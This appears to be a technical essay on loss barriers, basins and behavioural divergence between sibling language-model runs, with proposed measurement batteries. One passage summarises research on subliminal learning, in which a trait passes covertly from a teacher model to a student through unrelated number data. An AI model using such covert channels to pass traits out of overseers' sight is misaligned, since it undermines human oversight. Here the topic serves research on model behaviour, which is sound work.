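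Juneja and colleagues studied copies of BERT, a 12-layer encoder. An encoder reads a whole text at once, and BERT learned to fill in hidden words during pretraining. Models such as Pythia are decoders, which generate text one token at a time. Fine-tuning BERT to classify text adds a head, a small final layer with random initial weights that turns the model's output into a label.

Each copy learned one of three tasks:

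- **MNLI** (100 copies, which an earlier study had trained): decide whether one sentence implies another.
- **QQP** (100 copies): decide whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing.
- **CoLA** (48 copies): decide whether an English sentence is acceptable.

On MNLI and QQP, the copies differed in the head's initial weights and in data order. On CoLA, they differed only in data order.

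Each task also has a diagnostic set, which tests whether a model has learned more than the patterns of its training data. HANS, the set for MNLI, includes pairs such as "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse", which share every word although the first does not imply the second. A model that answers yes whenever the words overlap gets these pairs wrong. PAWS-QQP similarly reorders the words in questions. The diagnostic sentences for CoLA come from linguistics papers that were not used for its training set.

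The clustering worked as follows:

1. For every pair of copies, measure the loss on 512 held-out examples at 11 points along the straight line between them.
2. Convert the 11 losses into a single number, the convexity gap, and treat it as the distance between the two copies.
3. Group the copies by spectral clustering, a standard method for splitting items into groups based on their pairwise distances.
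4. Compare the groups' scores on the diagnostic set, which played no part in the clustering.

The convexity gap is the highest barrier on any stretch of the line, including stretches that start and end between the two models. It can detect humps that the ordinary barrier misses. If the loss at five points along a line is 0.40, 0.30, 0.38, 0.30 and 0.40, the ordinary barrier is zero because the loss never rises above its value at the ends. The convexity gap is 0.08 because the loss peaks at 0.38 between two points where it is 0.30. Clusters based on the ordinary barrier also predicted HANS scores, but much less well.

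### What the clusters had in common

The 100 MNLI copies split into a cluster of 88 and a cluster of 12. The table gives the average scores, measured as accuracy in percent for MNLI, F1 (which combines precision and recall) for QQP, and the correlation between a model's answers and the correct ones for CoLA.

| Task | Ordinary examples, larger cluster | Ordinary examples, smaller cluster | Diagnostic set, larger cluster | Diagnostic set, smaller cluster |
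|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4 | 83.9 | 30.1 | 9.6 |
| QQP | 87.9 | 87.2 | 43.6 | 42.4 |
| CoLA | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The two MNLI clusters differed by half a point on ordinary examples and by a factor of three on the word-overlap pairs in HANS. Juneja and colleagues describe the smaller cluster as bag-of-words models, which treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. The larger cluster seems to use sentence structure, but it also relies on structural shortcuts. For example, "If the train was late, Ana missed the concert" does not imply "The train was late", but a model that accepts any complete clause from the first sentence will predict that it does. Models in the larger cluster tended to make this mistake more often.

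The bag-of-words label is only approximate. Every word of "The train was late" also appears in the longer sentence, so a model that only matched words would get that example wrong too. The smaller cluster did relatively well on such examples, and Juneja and colleagues conjecture that its copies had failed to learn syntax. "Generalizing" is also a loose label for the larger cluster, which got 30% of the word-overlap pairs right, below the 50% expected from guessing.

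The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. On QQP, the clusters differed by only 1.2 points on the diagnostic set, and scores on ordinary examples predicted cluster membership better than diagnostic scores did. On CoLA, all the substantial barriers involved one of the 48 copies. That copy scored better than the others on the diagnostic set, but one model is too few to establish a pattern.

Juneja and colleagues tested several other explanations for the MNLI result. The sharpness of the loss around each copy poorly predicted its HANS score. They found nothing to align when they reordered the neurons within each attention head, so the clusters were probably not the same solutions with their neurons in a different order. However, distance in weight space separated the clusters about as clearly as the convexity gap did. They acknowledge that distance may determine a copy's strategy and that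 the basins may only keep the copies apart.

They also clustered the QQP copies at three stages of fine-tuning. Copies near the boundary between the clusters sometimes drifted toward the larger one, while those near the center of either cluster moved closer to that center. More fine-tuning would therefore not have moved most of the smaller cluster into the larger one, which is a small-scale version of basin commitment.

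### Why this matters for the sibling test

The MNLI copies sat in separate basins and failed on different examples, but their average loss and accuracy were nearly the same, so ordinary test scores would have given a developer little reason to choose between them. The loss barriers revealed the split without any diagnostic examples, even when measured on the training data. If pretraining siblings behave the same way, a high barrier could be a sign that chance still determines something other than the average loss.

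Copies in the same basin, with a low barrier between them, can still rely on a shortcut to quite different degrees. Within the larger MNLI cluster, accuracy on the word-overlap pairs had a standard deviation of 11 points, about half the gap between the two clusters' averages.

Curved paths are even less informative. Juneja and colleagues found a path of nearly constant MNLI loss between copies from the two clusters, but the HANS loss rose along it. Much of the region of low MNLI loss between the copies evidently consists of models that depend heavily on the shortcut.

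The noise in these experiments also differs from pretraining noise, because each MNLI and QQP copy started with its own random head. When Juneja and colleagues trained the head with the rest of BERT frozen before training everything together, the barriers shrank and the two MNLI clusters largely disappeared. Pretraining siblings have no equivalent of a random head, since they all start with the same weights. The CoLA copies differed only in data order, but only one of them left the main group.

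### Does longer pretraining remove the split?

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, with a slightly different objective and settings. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned copies of it on MNLI and found no clear clusters. These copies did much better than BERT's on the word-overlap pairs, but the barriers between them were about as large as those between the BERT copies. Longer pretraining may have removed the division into two strategies, but it did not bring the copies into one basin.

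In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of pretraining length within a single run. They pretrained a RoBERTa model from scratch, then fine-tuned two copies of each of several checkpoints on MNLI, starting from slightly different weights. The line between the two copies' weights was flatter for later checkpoints, and accuracy did not drop along it at all for checkpoints beyond step 6,250. By that step, the model had processed about 5% as many text sequences as BERT does in its whole pretraining.

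The two teams measured different things, which may explain why this seems to contradict the large barriers between Juneja and colleagues' RoBERTa copies. Qin and colleagues reported accuracy, which can stay level while the loss rises, and they set no threshold for a meaningful drop. The convexity gap also detects humps that a comparison with the endpoints would miss.

Qin and colleagues ran each experiment three times, so they could also have missed a split like BERT's. With clusters of 88 and 12, a random pair of copies falls in different clusters about 21% of the time, so about half the time, none of three pairs would show the split.

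They obtained similar results with T5, a model that reads a text and generates an answer. Fully fine-tuned copies stayed linearly connected when they had different data orders or slightly different starting weights, and even when they trained on separate halves of the data. Adapter tuning freezes the pretrained model and trains small added modules, which hold about 2.4% as many weights. Adapters that started from different random weights were not linearly connected. As with BERT, randomly initialized parts seem to push the copies apart.

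Kwok and colleagues found that more pretraining can also make fine-tuning less stable. They applied their small weight changes while fine-tuning BERT-style models from the three MultiBERT checkpoints mentioned earlier. The last checkpoint had the largest barriers on QNLI and RTE, two tasks similar to MNLI. They also fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a decoder, on GSM8K's school mathematics problems from checkpoints at 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. Later checkpoints again had higher barriers. The effect does not seem limited to text, since an image transformer given extra training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high as the version without it.

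They suggest that the last BERT checkpoint may have overfit its pretraining data and become brittle. As evidence, they cite its accuracy before fine-tuning, which was 44% on QNLI and 47% on RTE, compared with 52% to 54% for the earlier checkpoints. But both tasks have two possible answers, and the classification head had presumably not been trained yet, so all these scores are close to chance. After fine-tuning, the last checkpoint had the highest accuracy on all five tasks they tried, even though it was less stable.

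Each of these fine-tuning results averages only two runs, and some of the weight changes were larger than ordinary training noise. Kwok and colleagues also measured barriers on the training examples. A model that has nearly memorized those examples has a very low loss at both ends of the line, which leaves more room for the loss to rise in between. Better-pretrained models may memorize faster, which could explain part of the trend.

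The two sets of results may still be compatible. Qin and colleagues' early checkpoints came from a barely trained network, and almost any pretraining should make such a network more stable. Kwok and colleagues' earliest BERT checkpoint came 1% of the way through the run, so the large early improvement may have already happened by then. Connectivity could improve quickly at first and then rise or fall depending on the task.

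### The argument from convergence

Robert Kirk offered an explanation for the BERT results in a post on the Alignment Forum, *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*. He argues that fine-tuning today's largest language models is probably path-dependent, meaning that incidental details such as data order affect how the final model behaves. He says that he wrote the post in about two hours and that experiments could test its claims. The argument runs roughly as follows:

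1. Linearly connected models use similar mechanisms, so if fine-tuning always produces connected models, it is approximately path-independent.
2. Fine-tuned copies of BERT are often disconnected, while copies of RoBERTa and T5 are connected.
3. BERT was still far from convergence when its pretraining stopped, whereas RoBERTa and T5 trained for much longer.
4. The largest language models see their data only once, so they also stop far from convergence.
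5. Fine-tuning them should therefore be path-dependent, as it is for BERT.

Kirk also suggests a mechanism. A pretrained model has many features that could help with a new task, and many combinations of them fit the training examples equally well. Longer pretraining makes one set stand out, so every fine-tuning run uses it. If he is right, developers can't predict from the training recipe alone how a fine-tuned model will generalize.

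Some evidence supports the claim that connected models share mechanisms. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, which Kirk cites, found this for image classifiers trained to convergence, and the MNLI clusters also support it. But the spread within the larger MNLI cluster shows that the link is imperfect.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues give a reason to expect exceptions. They fine-tuned copies of image models on different tasks, and also examined published copies of T5. In these models, the internal features of a blend were approximately the blend of the two copies' features:

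f(aW₁ + (1 − a)W₂) ≈ a·f(W₁) + (1 − a)·f(W₂).

Here f is the features at any layer, W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two copies, and a is between 0 and 1. If this held exactly at every layer, including the output, the blend's output would be the weighted average of the two copies' outputs. By the earlier convexity argument for linear models, two copies with equal loss would then have no barrier between them, even if their strategies differed. On a word-overlap pair, one copy might answer yes and the other no, and the blend would be undecided. A low barrier may therefore mean only that fine-tuning kept both copies close to the shared checkpoint, where the network is nearly linear in its weights.

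*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports a small case in which two copies of an encoder were fine-tuned on the same examples with different seeds. The barrier between them was only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy, but they disagreed on 8.3% of decisions.

Kirk's claim about RoBERTa is the weakest step in his argument. He reads Juneja and colleagues as showing that RoBERTa's copies are connected, but they reported barriers of about the same size as BERT's. He also cites *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Fine-tuned Models*, which found that averaging fine-tuned RoBERTa copies works well, and Qin and colleagues' results on T5 and RoBERTa. He discounts Qin and colleagues' results because he thought each experiment used a single pair of models, although the paper reports three. Together, the evidence suggests that copies of models with longer pretraining can usually be averaged, but not that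 they always share a basin.

Convergence is also a doubtful explanation for the difference. Kwok and colleagues note that their BERT-style models were trained for about 100 passes over their pretraining data, yet the final checkpoint was the least stable on two tasks. By that measure, these models were much closer to convergence than any model trained on its data only once. OLMo is a fairer comparison with today's large models, and its fine-tuning became less stable as pretraining continued, the opposite of what Kirk's mechanism predicts. Kirk also predicts that models trained on more text for their size, such as LLaMA, will fine-tune more consistently than GPT-3, but none of these experiments compared such models.

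Kirk's conclusion could still be right even if convergence is not the reason. He notes that *Learning to summarize from human feedback* trained its reward models (models that score answers) with 3 to 10 seeds and kept the best, which improved performance, so the seed evidently mattered. By contrast, Chang and colleagues compared safety-trained copies of a single pretraining run and found almost the same refusal rates on individual prompts. The amount of path dependence probably varies with the task and with how much of the model starts from random weights.

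### Decoder models since 2025

Nobody appears to have repeated the 100-copy clustering experiment on a decoder. Kwok and colleagues came closest with their OLMo runs, but they compared pairs of copies and did not look for clusters or strategies.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that separately trained states share a basin. In each of 18 models, two states trained from different seeds learned the same rule, such as copying or a cipher. On the straight line between the two states, the point that followed the rule worst still kept a median of 98% of the improvement from training, while a line of the same length in a random direction kept none. In a similar test on French, German and Spanish, all 33 pairs were connected, even though one state in each pair had learned from correct answers and the other from a model following written instructions.

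These scores measure the behavior that both states learned, so they are closer to MNLI accuracy than to HANS accuracy. Two states could follow a rule equally well on familiar inputs but extend it differently to unfamiliar ones, and this test would not detect the difference.

In decoders, differences in how fine-tuned models generalize have so far appeared mostly between pretraining runs. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* taught Pythia-style models facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two facts. Models from ten pretraining seeds scored 0.21 to 0.32 at 160 million weights and 0.30 to 0.54 at 410 million. The paper then trained some of the weaker models to imitate a stronger model's internal representations during fine-tuning. One rose from 0.278 to between 0.47 and 0.56, about as high as the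 models it imitated. This model could therefore reach a good solution that ordinary fine-tuning had not found.

The seeds are independent runs from the suite that van der Wal and colleagues released, so they can't show when the difference arose. The experiment also didn't measure loss barriers. Fine-tuning sibling runs branched from several steps of one Pythia run would show how late in pretraining chance can still change the score.

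### Carrying the result back to pretraining

No one has published clusters of sibling pretraining runs, so it is unknown whether runs in different basins would also use different strategies. The MNLI result may not carry over to pretraining, because its two clusters used shortcuts that worked almost equally well on one narrow dataset. Pretraining text is far more varied, and a shortcut that works in one kind of document may fail in another, so the average loss should favor more general solutions. But sibling pretraining runs also have to learn features that the BERT copies already shared, so more of the outcome depends on chance.

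Averaging over so much text could also hide a difference in strategy. Suppose two siblings handle word order differently, and this matters for one token in a thousand. If the midpoint between them has a loss one nat higher on those tokens, the average loss rises by only 0.001 nats, far below the proposed threshold of 0.02. The siblings would count as in the same basin even though the midpoint handled word order badly. Measuring barriers separately on code, dialogue, mathematics and other kinds of text would make such differences easier to find. It could also show whether a run commits to different skills at different times.

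The number of siblings is a more serious problem. The protocol described earlier uses at least three per spawn point. If 12% of runs ended in a second basin, as on MNLI, three siblings would include both basins only 32% of the time. In the other 68% of cases, every pair would have a low barrier, and the run would seem to have committed when it had not. It would take 24 siblings to have a 95% chance of including at least one from the smaller basin. At the prices used earlier, training 24 siblings from a fifth of the way through the run would cost about $6,000 for Pythia-70M and about $86,000 for Pythia-1B.

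## Measuring how differently sibling models behave

Even if 24 siblings had a low barrier between every pair, they could still respond differently to requests that are rare in pretraining text. If one token in a million determined whether a model helps with a dangerous request, two siblings could make opposite choices with almost no effect on the barrier. To find such a difference, an experimenter has to compare the siblings' responses to chosen inputs.

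### Equal loss, different abilities

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, compared how useful models with nearly the same pretraining loss were for other tasks. In one experiment, models with 235 million weights learned to fill in hidden words in artificial sentences. The sentences came from a random grammar, so Liu and colleagues could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They trained simple classifiers to recover parts of the grammar from each model's internal representations. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in percent.

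| Pretraining | Loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| With an added objective designed to harm later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Hypothetical model that stores the exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The gap was smaller on real text. Two 330-million-weight models trained on novels reached the same loss of 1.85. After fine-tuning, the one trained without dropout and weight decay, two standard regularizers, scored 83.0% on a question-answering task, compared with 84.4% for the other.

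Liu and colleagues produced these differences by changing the training recipe, sometimes to cause damage on purpose. Siblings share a recipe and differ only by chance, so the gaps between them could be much smaller. But the model in the last row of the table has perfect predictions and the least useful representations of the three, so two siblings could give the same outputs at the end of pretraining and still respond differently to the same post-training. An experimenter should therefore compare them both before and after post-training.

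### KL divergence between two models' predictions

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. At one position in a text, let p(s) and q(s) be the probabilities that two siblings give to the next token s. Then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) ln [p(s) / q(s)],

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero only if the two siblings make identical predictions. KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) usually differ, so it is sensible to average the two.

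Two siblings can have the same loss but a large KL divergence between them. Suppose a sentence continues with one of two words, each half the time. One sibling gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the other gives 0.2 and 0.8. Both have an average loss of 0.92 nats, but the KL divergence between them is 0.83 nats.

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, approximated the KL divergence between models using only the total log-probability each model gave to each of 10,000 texts from the Pile. The KL divergence per text is approximately half the variance, across texts, of the difference between two models' log-probabilities. For example, if one model's log-probability is 10 nats higher on half the texts and 10 nats lower on the other half, the variance is 100 and the KL divergence is about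 50 nats per text. The texts averaged 972 bytes, so this is about 0.074 bits per byte.

Applying this to many pairs of models gave a scale:

| Comparison | Median KL divergence, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| One Pythia run, 1,000 steps apart, in the last 50,000 steps | 0.011 |
| One Pythia run, 1,000 steps apart, in the first 50,000 steps | 0.067 |
| Finished Pythia-410M runs with different seeds | 0.12 |
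| Models before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Models before and after rounding their weights to 8 bits | 0.44 |
| Finished Pythia models of different sizes | 0.48 |
| Random pairs from one model family | 0.95 |
| Random pairs from any family | 2.2 |

Only the Pythia rows allow close comparison, because the fine-tuning, rounding and family rows come from a separate collection of popular models and vary widely. Changing the seed changes a finished model's predictions about ten times as much as 1,000 late training steps do, but only a quarter as much as a typical change of model size.

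Average loss misses much of the difference between seeds. At about four bytes per token, the seed figure of 0.12 bits per byte is roughly 0.33 nats per token. Two runs of the same recipe usually differ in loss by about 0.01 nats, so their predictions differ by roughly 30 times as much as their losses.

Kishino and colleagues also tracked Pythia runs between steps 120,000 and 130,000. The squared distance the weights moved grew roughly in proportion to time, as in a random walk. The KL divergence from the starting point grew far more slowly, in proportion to time raised to the power of 0.15 for the 410-million-weight model and 0.33 for the 6.9-billion-weight model. With those exponents, ten times as many steps would multiply the divergence by only 1.4 to 2.1. Siblings could therefore drift far apart in weight space late in training while their outputs barely change, although the study measured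 single runs, not pairs of siblings.

### Agreement on individual answers

KL divergence is sensitive to every small change in probability, including changes that would never alter an answer. Cohen's kappa compares the answers themselves. It corrects the raw agreement between two models for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

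A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at the level of chance. If two siblings each answered 80% of the items correctly and their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the items and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would match on right-or-wrong 68% of the time. If they actually match on 80% of the items, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. On a 100-item test, both would get the same 70 items right and the same 10 wrong, and only one would be right on each of the other 20.

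Error consistency is kappa calculated on whether each answer is right or wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) used it to compare image-recognition networks with people. Kappa can also compare the options two models choose. If the correct option is A and the siblings choose B and C, their answers match under error consistency because both are wrong, but not under kappa on the chosen options. An experimenter should report both measures, since two siblings with different misconceptions might look alike under error consistency.

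Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two models are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of answers one model would have to copy from the other if it otherwise answered independently. In the example, copying 37.5% of the answers and matching by chance on 68% of the rest gives 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.68 = 0.80, the observed agreement.

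This interpretation fails when the models' accuracies differ. A model that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 70% of the time can match on at most 80% of the items, which limits kappa to 0.41. Kappa is zero if only one model answers every item correctly, and undefined if both do. Siblings usually have similar accuracy, so the larger problem for them is a test that is too easy or too hard. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing items so that the reference model gets about half of them right.

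### How far apart independent runs end up

Van der Wal and colleagues measured how well independent runs agree on multiple-choice questions, using the ten PolyPythias runs at each size. They calculated kappa between the options chosen by each run and those chosen by the seed 0 run. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by around step 10,000, and stayed there until the end of training. By the copying interpretation, two finished runs agree about as often as if one had copied half its answers from the other. The runs' accuracies were nearly the same, apart from the two runs with loss spikes mentioned earlier.

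Van der Wal and colleagues also compared each run's answers with those of its own final checkpoint. Agreement was about 0.5 at step 1,000, plateaued until about step 10,000, and then rose. At step 1,000, a run agreed more with other runs at the same step than with its own final checkpoint. They suspect that the early peak in agreement between runs is an artifact, because barely trained models may all choose the same wrong answer by default. If they are right, the high agreement at step 1,000 does not show that the runs had settled on anything.

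Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the per-token KL divergence between PolyPythias runs instead. They used five seeds at each size and 4,662 tokens of held-out text from the Pile. The runs went through four phases:

| Training steps | How the runs' predictions change | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | They start out similar and barely change | Untrained models give all tokens nearly equal probability |
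| 16 to 256 | They quickly become more alike | All the runs learn how common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | They quickly become less alike | The runs begin to use context, each in its own way |
| From 2,000 on | They slowly become more alike, faster in larger models | The models may be settling on similar ways to use context |

The loss fell throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the runs became better at predicting text even as they grew less alike. The smallest models never recovered from this divergence and finished about as far apart as they had started. The slow reconvergence began when the models became better at using earlier parts of a text, which researchers associate with induction heads (attention heads that continue repeated patterns). Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may stabilize training, but the only evidence is that the two changes happen at the same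 time. They also acknowledge that the learning rate warm-up, which ends during the divergence phase, could have distorted the early phases.

The pattern was similar when the models judged which of two sentences was grammatical. The MultiBERT runs, which have no public checkpoints between steps 0 and 20,000, also diverged and then slowly reconverged.

Predictions of common tokens and function words such as "the" became fairly stable across runs, while predictions of rare tokens and content words, such as nouns, kept diverging. On rare tokens, the models were further apart after training than before it. In a sample of tokens, the highest KL divergence was more than 200 times the lowest. The lowest values included word endings such as "ptions", which the preceding letters largely determine. The average divergence therefore understates how much two siblings differ on names, technical terms and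 other uncommon material.

The runs can reconverge even though kappa stays at 0.5 from step 10,000 onwards, because KL divergence depends on the probabilities the runs give each option, while kappa depends only on which options they choose. Suppose one run gives the correct option a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6. If training moves these to 0.8 and 0.7, the KL divergence falls, but both runs still choose the same option, so kappa doesn't change. Fehlauer and colleagues also argue that measures based on correlation can mislead early in training. Two untrained models have almost identical predictions, but their tiny deviations from equal probability are random, so the correlation between them is close to zero.

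### Disagreement between siblings

Independent runs can't show when their differences arose. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) appears to contain the only published sweep of siblings in language model pretraining, although it measured predictions rather than loss barriers. The aim was to learn whether siblings could replace independent runs in an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged.

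Their measure of disagreement, the spread, is the models' average loss minus the loss of the prediction made by averaging their log-probabilities. It equals the mean KL divergence from that averaged prediction to each model's own, so it is zero when all the models agree.

The siblings were small transformers that read text one character at a time. Each run trained on 200 bytes of text per weight, and the siblings split after 1, 5, 25 or 125 bytes per weight, or 0.5%, 2.5%, 12.5% and 62.5% of the run. After the split, they read the same remaining text in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues divided their spread by that of independent runs of the same size. The share of the spread that siblings lose by sharing the first part of training was roughly

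0.857 × (b/T)^0.445,

where b/T is the fraction of the run before the split. This formula can be compared with the random-walk estimate used earlier as a null hypothesis for the Pythia barriers. If the models' predictions changed in proportion to their weights, the spread would shrink with the squared distance between the siblings:

| Spawn point | Share of independent-run disagreement that remains | Share expected from the random walk |
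|---|---|---|
| 3% of the run | 82% | 93% |
| 20% | 58% | 53% |
| 50% | 37% | 11% |

Disagreement between siblings falls gradually the later they are spawned, with no step at which they suddenly start to behave alike. If a language model committed to a basin at 3% of the run, as ResNet-20 did, siblings spawned there would still disagree about four fifths as much as independent runs. Siblings spawned halfway also disagree more than three times as much as expected from the random walk. That fits the slow growth of KL divergence late in the Pythia runs, since a measure that rises quickly after a split and then levels off would still be high for siblings with only half a run to separate.

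The random-walk column assumes Pythia's learning rate schedule. The character-level models may have used a different one, so small differences between the columns mean little. The formula also fails near the end of a run. Siblings spawned at the last step are identical and should lose all of the spread, but the formula predicts that they lose only 86%. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted it to only four spawn points, on models much smaller than most of the Pythia suite, and call for tests in more varied settings.

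They found that siblings that split later had more strongly correlated weights at every size. They did not report barriers, so it remains unknown whether the disagreement between siblings changes when the barrier disappears. Measuring the barriers on the same models would answer this without further training, provided the final weights still exist.

The disagreement between separately trained models shrank slowly as the models grew. Across several families of public models and the character-level ones, it was proportional to the number of weights raised to a power between −0.08 and −0.20, so a tenfold increase in size removes 17 to 37% of it. If the trend continued, a thousandfold increase would still leave 25 to 58%. The disagreement was also larger, in some cases several times as large, on specialized text such as chess games, chemical formulas, sheet music in text form and formal proofs.

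### A battery of tests for siblings

A battery should cover familiar text, unfamiliar text, answers, longer responses and the traits that developers try to instill through post-training:

| Test | Measure | Source of the noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pretraining text | Per-token KL divergence, reported separately for rare tokens and for each kind of text | Replica runs |
| Unfamiliar text and diagnostic questions | Per-token KL divergence and kappa on chosen options | Replica runs |
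| Multiple-choice questions | Kappa on chosen options, and error consistency | Replica runs |
| Open-ended responses | Probability that each sibling gives to the other's responses | Two batches of responses from one sibling |
| Alignment-relevant traits, before and after the same post-training | Rate of the trait on each prompt | Repeated responses, and post-training with a different data order |

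The out-of-distribution tests should use text unlike the pretraining data. The specialized texts above are a reasonable start if the pretraining corpus contains little text of those kinds. Diagnostic questions should get different answers from models that use different strategies, as the word-overlap pairs did from the fine-tuned BERT copies.

All runs will answer most questions alike, so most questions are of little use for comparing them. An experimenter could find better ones with little compute by looking for questions on which five of the finished PolyPythias seeds disagree, then use the other five seeds to measure the reference level of disagreement between independent runs. Using the same seeds for both steps would exaggerate that level, since some questions would have been chosen only because those seeds happened to differ on them.

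Open-ended responses need their own test because small differences accumulate. The KL divergence over a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token. At 0.01 nats per token, which would look negligible on ordinary text, a 500-token response has a divergence of 5 nats. A response typical of one sibling would then be about 150 times less probable under the other. The experimenter can measure this by sampling responses y from sibling A and averaging ln p_A(y) − ln p_B(y), then doing the same with the siblings swapped. A rougher check is to train a classifier to predict which sibling produced each response. If its accuracy on unseen responses is no better than 50%, that classifier cannot tell the siblings apart.

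Alignment-relevant traits could include refusing harmful requests, admitting ignorance, and keeping to a correct answer when a user disagrees. Before post-training, a model only continues text, so the experimenter would compare the probabilities it assigns to two prepared continuations, such as a refusal and an agreement to help. The experimenter would then give every sibling identical post-training, with the same examples in the same order, and test for the same traits in the responses each one generates.

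The experimenter should record the rate on each prompt as well as the average, because Chang and colleagues found that models trained identically except for the random seed fail to refuse on different inputs.

The smallest Pythia models are unlikely to show these traits clearly, because they follow instructions poorly even after post-training. The sweep at one billion weights is probably the least compute-intensive place to look for them.

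An optional probe could detect similarities that none of these tests would show. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data that has nothing to do with the trait. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, fine-tuned a teacher model to favor a certain animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student on the numbers. They counted how often the student came to favor the animal more than every control student did. In one set of experiments, the teachers and students were Pythia-160M models that shared different parts of their pretraining:

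| What teacher and student share | Runs in which the preference passed on | Median increase in those runs, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initialization, with a different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, with a different initialization | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Models with the same initialization but different data orders are siblings spawned at step 0. If siblings that split later are more alike, the rate should rise from 47% towards 97% as the spawn point moves later. Tang and colleagues also found that some models teach well but learn poorly, so the experimenter should test each sibling as both teacher and student.

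The probe may not work on other models. In the OLMo experiments, which varied the pretraining corpus rather than the data order, the preference passed on in 37% of runs whether or not the models shared an initialization. The probe also measures compatibility between siblings, not a behavior that users would notice.

### Noise floors

A model that samples its responses can get different questions right each time it takes a test. Suppose a model always answers 60% of the questions correctly, always gets 20% wrong, and is right half the time on the remaining 20%. Its accuracy is 70%. If it takes the test twice, its results will match on average on 80% + 10% = 90% of the questions. Chance agreement is 58%, so its kappa with itself is 0.76, and two siblings can't be expected to agree more than that.

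The kappa between independent runs is the opposite reference point. If it is 0.50 and two siblings have a kappa of 0.65, the siblings show (0.76 − 0.65) / (0.76 − 0.50) = 42% of the disagreement that chance can produce. This fraction was proposed earlier as a measure of behavioral commitment.

KL divergence and multiple-choice answers are usually computed from probabilities, without sampling responses, so the remaining noise comes from the choice of texts or questions. With 10,000 texts, Kishino and colleagues estimated a standard error of 0.0024 bits per byte on a divergence of 0.11 between seeds. When they drew a new random sample of texts, the divergences between checkpoints of the 410-million-weight model had a correlation of 0.99 with the original ones. Both samples came from the Pile, so the result may not hold on other kinds of text.

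Klein and colleagues recommend bootstrapping to get a confidence interval for kappa. The experimenter draws a new test of the same length from the original questions, with repeats allowed, and recalculates kappa. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. They found that with 400 questions and a true kappa of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide. Since the width shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, an interval of 0.1 would take about 1,600 questions and one of 0.05 about 6,400. Estimates of kappa also tend to be too low on very easy or very hard tests with few questions.

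With deterministic arithmetic, sampling is the only source of baseline noise when comparing sibling models. Without it, rounding differences will also make replica runs produce models that really behave differently. An experimenter should subtract this difference to isolate the effect of data order, but keep it when testing whether a run had committed, because a run that rounding alone can redirect has not committed.

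### How many siblings a difference needs

A few siblings should be enough to detect differences in average KL divergence. The divergence between Pythia-410M seeds averaged 0.12 bits per byte, with a standard deviation of only 0.0071 across pairs. If the formula from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues held for Pythia, siblings spawned at 3% of the run would have a divergence of about 0.098, and those spawned at 20% about 0.070. That difference is four standard deviations, so three separate pairs (six siblings) at each spawn point would almost certainly detect it. An 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference (0.012 bits per byte) at the 5% significance level would require about seven pairs (14 siblings) at each spawn point.

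Detecting a difference in kappa would take more questions rather than more models. If disagreement on answers shrank in the same proportion, kappa would be about 0.59 for siblings spawned at 3% and 0.71 for those spawned at 20%. Distinguishing these values would take roughly 600 questions that the models get right half the time. This estimate leaves out variation between pairs, which nobody has measured for siblings, so at least three pairs would still be advisable.

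Individual traits are harder to test because this requires estimating how much a trait varies among siblings, which takes many more runs than estimating an average. The table gives the number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that the standard deviation of a trait score among siblings is above the noise floor, again at the 5% level. It assumes the scores are normally distributed.

| Standard deviation among siblings, relative to the floor | Siblings needed if repeated sampling from one model gives the floor | Siblings needed if replica runs give the floor |
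|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 | 7, plus 7 replicas |
| 2 times | 8 | 15, plus 15 replicas |
| 1.5 times | 20 | 40, plus 40 replicas |

Deterministic arithmetic would save most of this compute, because the experimenter could measure the floor precisely without training replicas. At the prices used earlier, training eight Pythia-1B siblings spawned a fifth of the way through the run would cost about $29,000, compared with $108,000 for 15 siblings and 15 replicas.

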